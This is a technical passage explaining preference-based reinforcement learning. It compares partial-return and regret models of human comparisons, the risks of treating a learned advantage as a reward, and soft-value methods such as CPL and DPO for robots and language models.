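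The problem can also arise without chance. Suppose an agent can leave a building through an exit with a reward of -10, or take a two-step detour with a reward of -4 per step. The detour is better because its rewards total -8. If each detour step had a reward of -6, the total would be -12 and the exit would be better. But in both cases, each detour step has a higher reward than the exit, so preferring the detour step in a single-step comparison doesn't show which route is better. Two-step clips would distinguish the cases because they can show the whole detour. Knox and colleagues show how to build a similar task for any fixed segment length by making the detour one step longer than the clips.

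With logistic noise, the answers contain the missing information in principle. The probability of preferring the winning gamble to the safe action is 0.99998 if winning gives a reward of 11 and 0.99988 if it gives 9, so a learner has to find out whether people prefer the safe action once in 60,000 such comparisons or once in 8,000. But under the regret model, people choose the gambling clip over the safe one 62 per cent of the time in the first case and 38 per cent in the second, and a few dozen answers are usually enough to tell the two cases apart.

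Relying on such rare errors is also fragile. If 10 per cent of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the two probabilities become 0.94998 and 0.94989. The difference between them would reach twice the sampling error only after about 20 million answers.

Knox and colleagues tested how chance outcomes affect learning from simulated preferences in grids of 25 cells. Some cells ended the episode with a win or a loss, each with probability ½, and one safe cell ended it with a reward of 50. Each dataset had 3,000 pairs of three-step segments. When a win gave a reward of 1,000 and a loss gave −50, learning from partial-return preferences produced a near-optimal policy in none of the ten grids, with or without noise in the preferences. When the rewards were 100 and −1,000, it did so in all ten grids with noise but in none without it. Learning from regret preferences succeeded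 in every grid under both sets of rewards. It also did so under two other sets, where learning from partial-return preferences succeeded too.

**Tasks that can end at different times.** Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change partial-return preferences between equally long segments, with or without noise, so the constant can't be learned from them. But it can change which behavior is best. In the corridor, adding 2 to each reward makes it best to stay away from the goal.

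Under the regret model, the change affects the predicted preferences. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent stands next to the goal. With a reward of −1 per step, entering the goal has no regret and stepping away has a regret of 1.71, so people choose the clip that enters the goal 85 per cent of the time. With a reward of +1 per step, entering the goal gives up an endless stream of rewards and has a regret of 9, so people choose that clip only about once in 8,000 comparisons. Under partial return, people are equally likely to choose either clip in both cases.

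Researchers who use partial return can work around the problem. Knox and colleagues add clips in which the episode ends early and the remaining steps have a reward of 0. For example, an agent that reaches the goal on the first of three steps gets −1, while one that is still walking after three steps gets −3. Adding 2 to each real step changes these totals to 1 and 3, which reverses the predicted preference. In simulations on 100 random grids, the partial-return model did worse without such clips, but the regret model seemed unaffected.

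This remedy assumes that people value the time after an episode at zero. That may be wrong if finishing early frees the agent for other useful work. Other researchers normalise the learned reward, penalise large weights or force every episode to the same length. Each of these methods also sets the reward's zero point, and Knox and colleagues criticise the papers that use them for not discussing what this assumes about the person's goals.

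**One-step segments with an unknown discount.** The partial return of a single step is its reward, so it doesn't depend on the discount factor. However, the discount factor can determine which policy is best, as it does for the agent that can earn 10 on its tenth step or 5 on its second. One-step comparisons under partial return show that 10 is better than 5, but not how long it is worth waiting for the 10.

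Regret depends on the discount even for a single step, because V* and Q* do. If the agent's first step commits it to one of the two rewards, the regret model predicts that people will prefer the step towards the reward of 10 with probability 0.99 without discounting, and 0.35 when γ is 0.9. Knox and colleagues treat a language model's response as a segment of length 1, and they consider the single-step case important because the best-known language models learned from comparisons between single responses.

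### How far the theorem reaches

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) still describes the regret model as more identifiable than partial return. The theorem behind this claim assumes conditions that no experiment can meet. It requires preferences over every possible pair of segments, and even a 10-by-10 grid in which Knox and colleagues collected comparisons from people has nearly 30 million pairs of three-step segments. It also assumes that the learner can consider every possible reward function and compute its optimal values exactly.

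The theorem also assumes that people judge by regret. If they judged by partial return, they would choose at random between any two clips of equal length in the corridor. A learner that assumed regret would then conclude that all actions are equally good, including walking away from the goal. The theorem therefore gives a reason to want people to judge by regret, but it is not evidence that they do.

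Partial return looks better under different assumptions. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed which changes to a reward function leave various kinds of data unchanged. They assume that the discount factor is known, that terminal states give zero reward and that people can compare segments of any length, including an empty one. If people's preferences follow the logistic formula with partial returns, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition exactly.

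The empty segment has a partial return of 0, so a person prefers a single step with reward r to the empty segment with probability p = 1/(1 + e^{−r}), which gives r = log(p/(1 − p)). If a person prefers the step 27 per cent of the time, the step's reward is −1. These comparisons fix the zero point of the reward, and the discount factor is known from the start, so two of the three failures disappear.

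The third depends on the noise. Skalse and colleagues show that in some tasks, error-free comparisons do not even determine the optimal policies, which agrees with the result of Knox and colleagues. Error-free answers are less informative than noisy ones because only the frequency of errors shows how large a difference is. Skalse and colleagues stress that this information depends on the exact form of the noise, and that many other kinds would not provide it.

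Regret preferences with logistic noise determine the optimal advantage function, A*, which contains more information than the set of optimal policies but less than the reward. How often people choose a segment over an optimal one determines the segment's regret. For instance, if they choose it 1.8 per cent of the time, its regret is 4. When every action after the first is optimal, the first action accounts for all of the segment's regret, so these comparisons determine A* for every state and action. By the performance difference lemma, A* and the transitions together determine the regret of every policy in a discounted task, and so the ranking of all policies. This ranking is useful when training doesn't find an optimal policy and has to settle for a good one. Error-free regret preferences are guaranteed to determine only the set of optimal policies.

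Skalse and colleagues prove that A* determines the reward up to two kinds of change. One is potential-based shaping, which is harmless. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. In the risky choice, payments of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss have the same average as 11 and −10, so all regrets are the same under both rewards, and regret preferences can't be used to distinguish them.

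As long as the odds stay even, this doesn't change what the agent should do. But suppose the learned reward is reused in a setting where the chance of winning is only 1 in 10. Under the learned payments of 1 and 0, the risk is worth 0.1, so the agent takes it. Under the true payments, the agent loses 7.9 on average. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For any action whose outcome probabilities differ between the old and new environments, the average learned reward in the new one could be any number. The result requires rewards that depend on the next state, since otherwise no reward can be moved between outcomes.

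## Treating a learned advantage as a reward

Most researchers who fit a reward function to comparisons assume that people judge segments by partial return. If people judge by regret instead, the fitted function estimates the optimal advantage A*, not the reward. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox and colleagues find that mistaking this estimate for a reward often does little harm, which may explain why the partial-return model has worked so well.

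Both preference models have the same form. The score of a segment is the sum of some function g over its steps:

f(σ) = g(s₀, a₀, s₁) + g(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … , up to the last transition of σ

If g is r, this gives the partial-return model, and if g is A*, it gives the regret model. Fitting finds the g that makes people's answers most probable, whether the researcher interprets g as a reward or an advantage. In the corridor without a far wall, people who judge by regret answer as if a step towards the goal scored 0 and a step away scored −2. With enough data, a researcher who assumes partial return will recover these two numbers, up to a constant, and interpret them as rewards, although the true reward is −1 in both directions.

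A researcher who believes that g is a reward runs a reinforcement learning algorithm on it, while one who believes that g is A* can skip this step and have the agent take the action with the highest g in each state. Knox and colleagues call this agent greedy.

### If the advantage is exact

Suppose that the fit recovers A* exactly, and that an agent then trains on A* as if it were the reward. The highest A* in any state is 0. Knox and colleagues prove that for every reward function with this property, the best action is simply the one with the highest immediate reward:

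1. No reward is above 0, so no policy has a value above 0.
2. Every state has an action with a reward of 0. A policy that always takes such an action has the value 0, so the optimal value of every state is 0.
3. The optimal action value is the immediate reward plus γ times the average optimal value of the next state. The second term is 0, so the optimal action value equals the immediate reward, which here is A*_r(s, a).
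4. The optimal actions under the new reward are therefore those with A*_r(s, a) = 0. These are also the optimal actions under r.

The optimal policies are therefore the same in a discounted task. Without a discount, they can differ, for the same reason that the identifiability theorem fails in the maze with no penalty for moving.

Since γ multiplies zero in step 3, the discount factor used in training makes no difference. The person's own discount factor still matters, because A* depends on it. If a person with a γ of 0.9 judges the agent that can earn 5 on its second step or 10 on its tenth, the 5 is worth more to them, so A* is 0 for the step towards the 5 and about −0.6 for the step towards the 10. An agent trained on these values chooses the 5 even if its own γ is 1.

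The shaping theorem leads to the same conclusion. With V* as the potential, the shaped reward is

r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + γV*(s') − V*(s)

and its average over next states is Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is A*(s, a). In the risky choice with a winning payment of 11, the shaped reward is 10.5 for a win, −10.5 for a loss and −0.5 for playing safe. A win and a loss average to 0, the advantage of taking the risk. Ng, Harada and Russell had already singled out V* as an especially good potential because it leaves the agent so little to learn. A designer can rarely use it, since finding V* means solving the task first. People who judge by regret supply this information in their answers.

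Knox and colleagues also tested whether using an estimated advantage, written Â, as the reward speeds up learning. They fitted Â to 100,000 error-free regret preferences in each of 100 random grids. Q-learning improved faster with Â than with the true reward r, and faster still with the exact A*. However, the set-up favoured using the advantage as the reward. Knox and colleagues tuned the algorithm's settings on learned advantage functions, and every action value started at 0, which is already correct for optimal actions under A*. The training was also unnecessary because, as they point out in the 2024 version of the paper, the greedy agent did better than all the agents that had to learn.

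### Errors that keep an agent from finishing

An estimate Â contains errors, so its highest value in a state may not be 0. If the highest value is 0 in every state, the proof above applies to Â too, and training on Â leads to the same behaviour as acting greedily on it. Otherwise the two behaviours can differ.

One source of such errors is a constant added to every step's score, which comparisons between equally long segments can't determine. Suppose the fit adds 1.5 to every step in the corridor, so that a step towards the goal scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5. The greedy agent still walks to the goal. An agent that treats these scores as rewards earns a total of 1 each time it steps away and back, so it never finishes.

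A negative constant can make an agent end the episode too early. Suppose a trapdoor ten cells from the goal ends the episode with a reward of −15. V* is −10 there, so the trapdoor has an advantage of −5. If the fit subtracts 1 from every step, walking to the goal gives a total of −10 and the trapdoor gives −6. The agent trained on Â therefore takes the trapdoor, while the greedy agent keeps walking.

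The error need not be the same everywhere. If Â is 2.5 too high for both actions in a single cell, the greedy agent's choices don't change, but the agent that treats Â as a reward can collect 0.5 each time it steps out of the cell and back. Potential-based shaping was designed to fix this same problem with the simple bonus.

Knox and colleagues use loops, segments that start and end in the same state, to predict when the two agents will differ. With the exact A* in an undiscounted task without chance, the values cancel around a loop, which leaves its true total reward (−2 for a step away and back). With Â, the total can have the wrong sign:

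- If some loop has a positive total, the agent trained on Â can repeat it for ever and will avoid terminal states. This is harmful when the true task is to finish.
- If every loop has a negative total, the agent will finish. This is harmful when the best behaviour is to carry on indefinitely.

When the bias happens to suit the task, the agent trained on Â should do at least as well as the greedy one.

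They tested this prediction in 1,080 runs, covering 90 grids of at most ten cells, datasets of 10, 100 or 1,000 preferences, segments of one or two steps, and preferences with and without noise. The optimal behaviour was to finish in 60 of the grids and to continue forever in the other 30. The two agents performed differently in only 75 runs, and the difference went in the predicted direction in 73 of them. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal. The prediction came from an analysis of 90 small grids, apparently the same ones, so this was probably not an independent test. Knox and colleagues also don't know what determines whether the best loop will have a positive or negative total, so a designer can't tell in advance which bias to expect.

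Including clips that continue after the end of an episode reduces the problem. Steps after the end score 0 and involve no regret, so people who judge by regret choose at random between a clip that reaches the goal and then idles and one in which the agent is still taking optimal steps towards the goal. To match these choices, the fit has to score optimal steps near 0 too. In 30 random grids, including such clips brought the highest Â in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. As a result, agents trained on Â as a reward did much better, while greedy agents did about the same.

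Knox and colleagues conclude that when episodes vary in length, mistaking the advantage for a reward works only with the extra clips, which few researchers add. Many instead make all episodes the same length, perhaps because they ran into this problem. Even with the extra clips, an arbitrary bias for or against finishing an episode often remains.

One could also subtract the highest Â in each state from the estimates there. In 90 small grids, this removed every difference between the two agents. But Knox and colleagues advise against it, because it is safe only if people judge by regret. If they judge by partial return, the fitted score in the corridor is −1 for every step. Subtracting the highest score in each cell then makes every score 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to reach the goal.

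### When the environment changes

One reason to learn a reward function is to reuse it when the environment changes. A* is less suitable for this because it depends on the environment's transitions at the time people made their comparisons.

For example, if the corridor is bent into a ring of ten cells, one of which is the goal, an agent three steps from the goal in one direction is seven steps from it in the other. Each step along the short route has an advantage of 0. On the long route, the first two steps have an advantage of −2 each, and the remaining five have 0 because the agent is then halfway round the ring from the goal. If someone then builds a wall across the short route, just before the goal, the agent should turn round and walk the seven steps under the true reward of −1 per step. Under the old A*, the long route has a total advantage of −4, while every step towards the wall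 and every push against it has an advantage of 0. An agent trained with the old A* as its reward therefore stays at the wall, as does an agent that acts greedily on the old A*.

This is consistent with the shaping theorem, because A* assigns a fixed number to the action, based on where that action used to lead. If the shaped reward still depended on the next state, a push against the wall would earn −1, because the agent stays in the same cell and the V* terms cancel. The agent would then soon prefer the long way round.

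Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) encountered this problem in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* when learning from demonstrations instead of comparisons. The simplest version of their method recovers the expert policy's advantage function, which they describe as "heavily *entangled*" with the environment. In some of their tests, agents trained on this function copied the expert's old behaviour after the environment had changed.

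Their solution is to learn a reward that depends only on the state, and a separate potential that absorbs any shaping. If the transitions are deterministic and meet a further condition, and the true reward also depends only on the state, this recovers the true reward and V*, each up to a constant. Agents retrained on these rewards in changed environments behaved optimally or nearly so. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state rules out tasks like the risky choice, where it depends on the action and its outcome.

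Researchers can instead use comparisons to fit r itself under the regret model, then compute new optimal values after the change. This is harder because every adjustment to r̂ during fitting also changes the optimal values used in the model's predictions. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) calls the existing algorithms brittle because they approximate these changing values and assume a linear or tabular reward function.

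### Scores for replies in a conversation

Knox and colleagues also apply their argument to language models. In a conversation with a chatbot, the state is everything written so far, an action is a whole reply, and the user's next message determines the next state. Raters compare single replies to the same message, and a reward model learns to score replies from these comparisons. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely, one reply at a time.

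If the scores are rewards, the chatbot should maximise their total over the conversation, but the training ignores everything after the current reply, as if the discount factor γ were 0. Knox and colleagues point out that the developers of such systems give no reason for this choice. The data can't determine γ either, because the partial return of a single step doesn't depend on it.

If raters judge by regret, the scores are advantages. Choosing the reply with the highest score at each turn is then the right policy for the whole conversation, whatever the discount factor. Not a line of code has to change. Knox and colleagues interpret the training of OpenAI's ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2 in this way. (A language model also produces each reply one word or word fragment at a time, and developers often treat this as a decision process too. That is a method for finding a high-scoring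 reply and involves no interaction with the user.)

A request with two equally likely meanings shows how much depends on what raters do. Suppose that answering ends the conversation, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A clarifying question has a reward of −0.1 because it is a nuisance, but it guarantees a correct answer on the next turn.

| Reply | Immediate reward | Q* | A* |
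| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guess the meaning and answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Ask which meaning the user intends | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

Training on immediate rewards produces a chatbot that guesses, and training on advantages one that asks.

The main argument for the advantage reading is that it makes sense of a procedure that works well but otherwise seems arbitrary. It also leads to different methods in some cases. In the short talk *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, Knox (2023) considers what happens if raters compare sequences of several replies. With γ = 0, the partial-return model counts only the first reply, while the regret model adds up the advantages of all of them.

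In the talk, Knox calls the idea that raters judge by regret a hypothesis. The success of existing chatbots can't confirm it, because the algorithm is the same whether the learned function is interpreted as a reward or an advantage. The comparisons that Knox and colleagues collected from people come from a grid game, where the best course of action is much easier to see than in a conversation. To judge a reply by its advantage, a rater has to anticipate what the user will write next and how well the chatbot could respond.

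Comparisons between replies to the same message also can't distinguish A* from Q*, because V* is the same for both replies and cancels. They leave a constant undetermined for each state of the conversation. This doesn't matter while training only compares replies to the same message. But if a developer added up the scores over a whole conversation, these constants could act like the error in a single cell of the corridor and give the chatbot a reason to prolong the conversation or cut it short.

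### Later evidence on how raters judge replies

Some later work suggests that raters don't look ahead enough. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) observed that leading models often guessed what an ambiguous request meant. They speculate that raters, who see only the conversation so far, prefer a complete but presumptuous answer over a clarifying question whose usefulness they can't assess. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the proposal that raters judge by optimal advantage, though Knox also co-wrote that proposal.

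Zhang and colleagues instead labelled each clarifying question according to whether it led to the answer the user wanted on the next turn. Compared with standard labels, this raised three models' F1 scores by 4 to 5 per cent. F1 combines the share of expected answers that a model gives with the share of its answers that are correct. But the users were simulated, so the experiment did not test how human raters judge.

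Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, also argue that raters can hardly evaluate a question without seeing how the user responds. They trained models to teach a simulated student, with a language model as the rater. For one version, the rater judged single replies and was told to consider their effect on the whole conversation. For another, it compared complete conversations. The version trained on complete conversations beat the other in 55 per cent of direct comparisons using a smaller model and 82 per cent using a larger one. Asking the rater to look ahead was therefore not enough here, although people might be better at it than the language model.

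*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scored each reply by simulating the next few turns and evaluating the resulting conversation, which is close to estimating the reply's action value under the current policy. On a document-writing task, training on these scores worked better than training on scores for the immediate reply. In a study with 201 people, users were 17.6 per cent more satisfied with the resulting assistant than with assistants trained without such scores, and spent 10.4 per cent less time. However, the immediate scores came from automatic measures, so they may have left out long-term effects that a human rater would have considered. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes a wider move towards training on whole conversations, which would be less necessary if scores for single replies were already accurate advantages.

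Kim and colleagues argue for a regret reading by citing psychological research which finds that people imagine how events will continue and compare them with alternatives. Their regret-based method mostly did better than direct preference optimisation, a common way of training a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Results were mixed against KTO, a method based on a psychological theory of how people weigh gains and losses. But their data can't show how people judge. Language models generated the responses, and in the mathematics experiments the preferred solution was the correct one. No rater was involved in those experiments, so the method's gains there can't have come from a better model of human raters.

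## Soft values and learning a policy directly from preferences

The regret model is hard to fit because the optimal values change along with r̂. Giving the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably avoids this problem, because its optimal policy then determines the advantage of every action. A learner can therefore fit a policy directly to the comparisons, without a reward function or value estimates.

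### A bonus for randomness

The entropy-regularised objective adds −α log π(a|s) to every reward, where log is the natural logarithm:

maximise E_π( Σ_t γ^t ( r(s_t, a_t) − α log π(a_t|s_t) ) )

The bonus is large for actions the policy rarely takes. Its average in a state is α times the policy's entropy in that state. The entropy is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and log n if it chooses evenly among n actions. The number α, called the temperature, sets how much reward the agent will give up for randomness.

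Value functions for this objective are called soft values. The soft Q*(s, a) includes the bonuses for all later actions but not the one for a itself:

Q*(s, a) = E_{s'}( r(s, a, s') + γ V*(s') )

In each state, the agent chooses the probabilities π(a|s) that maximise Σ_a π(a|s) ( Q*(s, a) − α log π(a|s) ). We can find the maximum in three steps:

1. Let Z be the sum of exp(Q*(s, a)/α) over all actions, and let p(a) = exp(Q*(s, a)/α)/Z. These numbers are positive and sum to 1, so they are a possible policy for s.
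2. By the definition of p, Q*(s, a) = α log Z + α log p(a). Inserting this turns the sum into α log Z − α Σ_a π(a|s) log( π(a|s)/p(a) ).
3. The remaining sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of π from p. It is 0 if the two are equal and positive otherwise, so the best policy is p and its value is α log Z.

This gives the soft value and the optimal policy:

V*(s) = α log Σ_a exp( Q*(s, a)/α )

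π*(a|s) = exp( ( Q*(s, a) − V*(s) )/α )

Taking logarithms in the second line gives the identity on which the rest of this section depends:

A*(s, a) = α log π*(a|s)

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions worth −1 and −3, and then the episode ends. With α = 1, V* is log(e⁻¹ + e⁻³), or about −0.87, and the agent takes the better action with probability 0.88. It receives an average reward of −1.24 and an average bonus of 0.37, which add up to V*. The soft advantages are −0.13 and −2.13. They differ by 2, just as the ordinary advantages of 0 and −2 do, but even the better action has a negative soft advantage.

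Developers of language models usually want the model to stay close to a reference policy π_ref, so they replace the bonus with a penalty of α log( π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ). The same derivation then gives

V*(s) = α log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp( Q*(s, a)/α )

A*(s, a) = α log( π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) )

If the reference policy takes each of the two actions half the time, the optimal policy is the same as before, but V* is −1.57 and the advantages are 0.57 and −1.43.

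### Replacing advantages with log-probabilities

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues introduced a method based on this identity in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, or CPL. The regret model scores a segment by the discounted sum of its advantages. CPL puts α log π in place of each advantage:

score(σ) = Σ_t γ^t α log π(a_t|s_t)

loss(π) = − Σ log( exp score(σ⁺) / ( exp score(σ⁺) + exp score(σ⁻) ) )

The second sum runs over all comparisons, where σ⁺ is the segment the person preferred and σ⁻ is the other one. The policy is the only unknown in the loss, so fitting it is ordinary supervised learning and requires no access to the environment.

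In the choice between −1 and −3, people who follow the regret model prefer the better action 88 per cent of the time. The loss is smallest when α log π is 2 higher for the better action. With α = 1, the policy then takes the better action with probability 0.88, as often as people prefer it. With α = 0.5, the same answers give a probability of 0.98.

Hejna and colleagues prove that, with unlimited preferences from the regret model under soft advantages, CPL recovers π* exactly, provided the network can represent it. The argument can be put as follows:

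1. At the minimum, the predicted probabilities equal the true ones for every pair. Let D be the learned advantage minus the true one. Its discounted sum must then be the same for all segments.
2. Two segments that differ only in their last action therefore have the same D for that action. So in the last state, D is the same for every action.
3. The values of exp(A*/α) in a state are probabilities and sum to 1. The same is true of the learned advantages. Adding a constant D to every advantage would multiply the sum by exp(D/α), so D must be 0.
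4. States that only appear earlier in segments follow in the same way, working backwards.

(The published proof instead sums over the last action. For segments longer than one step, that works as written only if γ = 1.)

Step 3 also shows why CPL avoids the problem of constant shifts, such as the extra 1.5 per step that kept the corridor agent from finishing. A policy can't contain this error, because adding 1.5 to every log-probability would make the probabilities in each state sum to about 4.5 instead of 1.

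Even with little data, CPL learns a policy π that is optimal for some reward function, but that function may be quite unlike the person's. One such function is α log π. Under this reward, the sum of the reward and entropy bonus that a policy π' receives in each state averages −α times the KL divergence of π' from π. This average is never positive, and it reaches its maximum of zero when π' equals π.

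CPL still has some of the difficulties of the regret model. It assumes that the learner knows the person's discount factor, and the policy it learns is tied, like the optimal advantage, to the environment in which people made their comparisons.

### What limited data leave open

The loss depends only on differences between the scores of segments that people compared. Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions. People compare only the first two actions and choose each equally often, so any policy that gives those two equal probability fits perfectly. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fit, but so do 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which make the policy usually choose an action that nobody has judged.

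This is normal with real data, since there are usually far more state-action pairs than comparisons. CPL remedies it by multiplying the score of the losing segment by a number λ between 0 and 1. In the example, with α = 1 and λ = ½, the loss per comparison rises from 0.69 to 0.88 for the first policy and to 1.43 for the second, so training now favours the first policy, which stays with actions in the data.

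This correction is a form of pessimism, and with it the theorem no longer holds exactly. Given unlimited answers about the actions worth −1 and −3, a learner with λ = ½ would take the better action 93 per cent of the time instead of 88. That may be harmless in itself, but the fitted log-probabilities are no longer exact advantages.

### Tests on robots and later extensions

In 2023, Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, such as opening a drawer. They recorded agents that succeeded about half the time, cut the recordings into 64-step segments and labelled pairs by regret, which they estimated with a fully trained agent. The main method they compared it with fitted a reward function as if people judged by partial return, then used that function for offline reinforcement learning.

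With one comparison for every two segments, CPL did better on five of the six tasks when the agent observed the state as numbers, and the two methods performed about equally on most tasks when it observed camera images. When every segment was compared with every other, CPL did better on four of the image tasks and tied on a fifth. It also trained 1.6 times as fast and used less than a quarter of the parameters.

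The labels in these tests were generated to follow the regret model, so the tests measure how well the algorithm learns, not how people judge. Another test used 100 or 500 human preferences on each of four datasets of simulated walking and hopping. The team first trained a model to predict the human answers, then used it to label many more pairs. CPL beat the two-stage method on three datasets but scored 48 against 72 on the fourth. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the preferences there did not follow regret, because a single person had labelled the pairs by rules fixed in advance.

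Cho, Ju and colleagues later reported improvements on MetaWorld in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025), using a method that also accounts for which policy produced each segment. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) still uses CPL to learn from regret-based preferences, because CPL avoids reinforcement learning.

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) extends the version with a reference policy to tasks with safety limits. People compare segments and also label each one as safe or unsafe. A segment's score is a constant times the discounted sum of log(π/π_ref) over its steps. A second loss pushes the scores of safe segments above the average score and those of unsafe segments below it. The method treats this loss as a constraint on the policy while it fits the preferences, so it needs no separate model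 of rewards or costs.

Gong and colleagues report that, in control tasks with both synthetic and human feedback, their method outperformed even methods with access to the true rewards and costs. The weakness on finite data also applies to safety, since an action that appears in no segment has no label.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, applies the same substitution to language models. Rafael Rafailov and others introduced it in 2023, shortly before CPL. The state is a prompt x, the action is a whole response y, and the episode then ends. With no later rewards, Q* equals r, and the identity for a reference policy becomes

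r(x, y) = α log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + V*(x)

Computing V*(x) would require a sum over every possible response. But both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so V*(x) cancels and the loss is

loss(π) = − Σ log( 1 / ( 1 + exp( −α ( log( π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ) ) ) )

DPO's derivation assumes that people judge by reward, while CPL's assumes that they judge by regret. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is the special case of CPL with a reference policy and one-step segments from the same state. In this case the two assumptions lead to the same predictions because V*(x) cancels.

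Suppose people prefer one response to another 88 per cent of the time and α is 0.1. To fit this preference, training has to change the ratio between the two responses' probabilities by a factor of e²⁰, about 485 million. A language model calculates a response's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so a change this large requires only about 10 per cent per token when spread over 200 tokens.

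### From responses to tokens

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive DPO again with each token as an action. The state is the prompt plus all tokens so far, transitions are deterministic, and there is no discount. The reward for a token is then

r(s_t, a_t) = α log( π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t) ) + V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t+1})

When we add these rewards over a text of n tokens, the intermediate values cancel:

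Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) = Σ_t α log( π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t) ) + V*(s_0) − V*(s_n)

Two complete responses to the same prompt have the same V*(s_0), and V*(s_n) is 0 for both, so these terms drop out of the comparison. The token log-ratios sum to the log-ratio of the whole response, so the loss is exactly the DPO loss.

If the texts are unfinished, V*(s_n) remains. Suppose two partial solutions to a mathematics problem have earned no reward so far, and their last states have soft values of 0.9 and 0.2. Partial return predicts that people will choose each half the time. Multiplied by α, their sums of log-ratios differ by 0.7, which predicts that people will choose the first solution 67 per cent of the time. The regret model makes the same prediction, because it scores a segment by summing its soft advantages, wherever the segment starts or ends. Anyone who applies the DPO formula to unfinished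 responses therefore assumes the regret model.

Kim and colleagues write that the state-dependent term no longer cancels once the actions are tokens or reasoning steps. This is true of the unfinished solutions they want to compare, but the term still cancels for complete responses to one prompt. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also derives a link between the token-level preference model and regret.

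Rafailov and colleagues conclude that any language model's raw output scores, called logits, are optimal soft action values for some reward function, because a model turns logits into probabilities by the same formula that turns Q* into π*. Because a text only grows, the agent can't return to an earlier state, so one can calculate the values backwards from the end without a discount. This holds even for a badly trained model, so the reward function may not be one that anyone would want.

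The comparisons constrain only the sums of the token values, so whether the individual values are meaningful has to be tested. Rafailov and colleagues inserted a false salary and a false job title into a summary of an online post. A model trained with DPO gave low log-ratios to the false tokens and left most others nearly unchanged. They had only a few such examples and called for larger studies. They also found that GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries 10 to 15 per cent more often when they searched for more probable summaries, keeping five candidates at a time. With more candidates, the summaries became much longer and their quality fell.

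Building the token-level view into the training algorithm has had mixed results. In tests by Kim and colleagues, a token-level variant of DPO that adds a penalty at each token did worse than ordinary DPO on all the general preference benchmarks. It also did worse on all five mathematics benchmarks with a smaller model, but better on four of them with a larger one.

The soft framework explains why preferred responses often become less likely during DPO training. The average of log(π/π_ref) over responses from the reference policy is minus a KL divergence, so it must fall below its initial value of 0 when the policy changes. Developers often train the reference policy to imitate the preferred responses, which makes those responses typical of it. Their average log-probability then falls during DPO, while that of the rejected responses falls faster. The lost probability goes to responses outside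 the data, as in the example with three actions.

### How soft values change regret

Under ordinary values, a regret of 0 means an action is optimal. With an entropy bonus, the regret of an action is −α log π*(a|s), which is positive unless the policy always takes that action. In the corridor without a far wall, with α = 1 and no discount, V* is −0.82d. A step towards the goal has a regret of 0.18 and a step away has a regret of 1.82, compared with 0 and 2 under ordinary values. With α = 0.5, the regret of a step towards the goal is about 0.01. If α is above 1.44, the bonus for choosing at random exceeds the penalty for a step, and the agent can collect unlimited value by wandering.

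A penalty for leaving a reference policy can make regret negative, because the best action has a positive advantage unless all actions have the same Q*. "Regret" then measures how an action compares with what the reference policy tends to do, after accounting for the penalty.

These changes don't matter if they add the same amount to both segments. Between two actions in the same state, V* cancels, so the order depends only on Q*. When the states differ, the number of good options in each matters. Suppose an agent has four equally good actions in one state and takes one of them, while in another state it has two actions and takes the one that is worse by 0.5. Both choices end the episode. Ordinary regret is 0 for the first choice and 0.5 for the second, so the regret model predicts that people will prefer the first 62 per cent of the time. With α = 1, soft regret is log 4, or 1.39, for the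 first and 0.97 for the second. The prediction falls to 40 per cent, so the model now ranks the suboptimal choice above the optimal one.

For single choices like these, an entropy bonus raises regret by at most α log n, where n is the number of available actions, so it can reverse a ranking only if the ordinary regrets differ by less than that. Over several steps, Q* also changes because it includes the bonuses for later choices. With α = 1, an action that has a reward of −0.5 but leads to a state with four equally good ways to finish has a soft value of −0.5 + log 4 ≈ 0.89. This is higher than the soft value of an action that has a reward of 0 but leads to a state with only one way to finish.

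People who judge by ordinary regret would not favour an action merely because it leaves more ways to finish, but CPL can sometimes still fit their answers. In the corridor, they score a step towards the goal 0 and a step away −2. A policy that gives these steps probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 reproduces every comparison between equally long clips, because its log-probabilities are 0.13 lower than the scores in every cell and this constant cancels. When some states have more good actions than others, the constant differs between states, and no policy can fit all the answers exactly.

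## Which value function a person's preferences reflect

The regret model assumes that people judge clips by the true V* and Q*. People will judge by other values if they misunderstand the environment or expect the agent to keep making mistakes after the clip ends. Several groups have built preference models around these possibilities. The same preferences can lead to different policies depending on which values the learner assumes people use.

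### Beliefs that may be wrong

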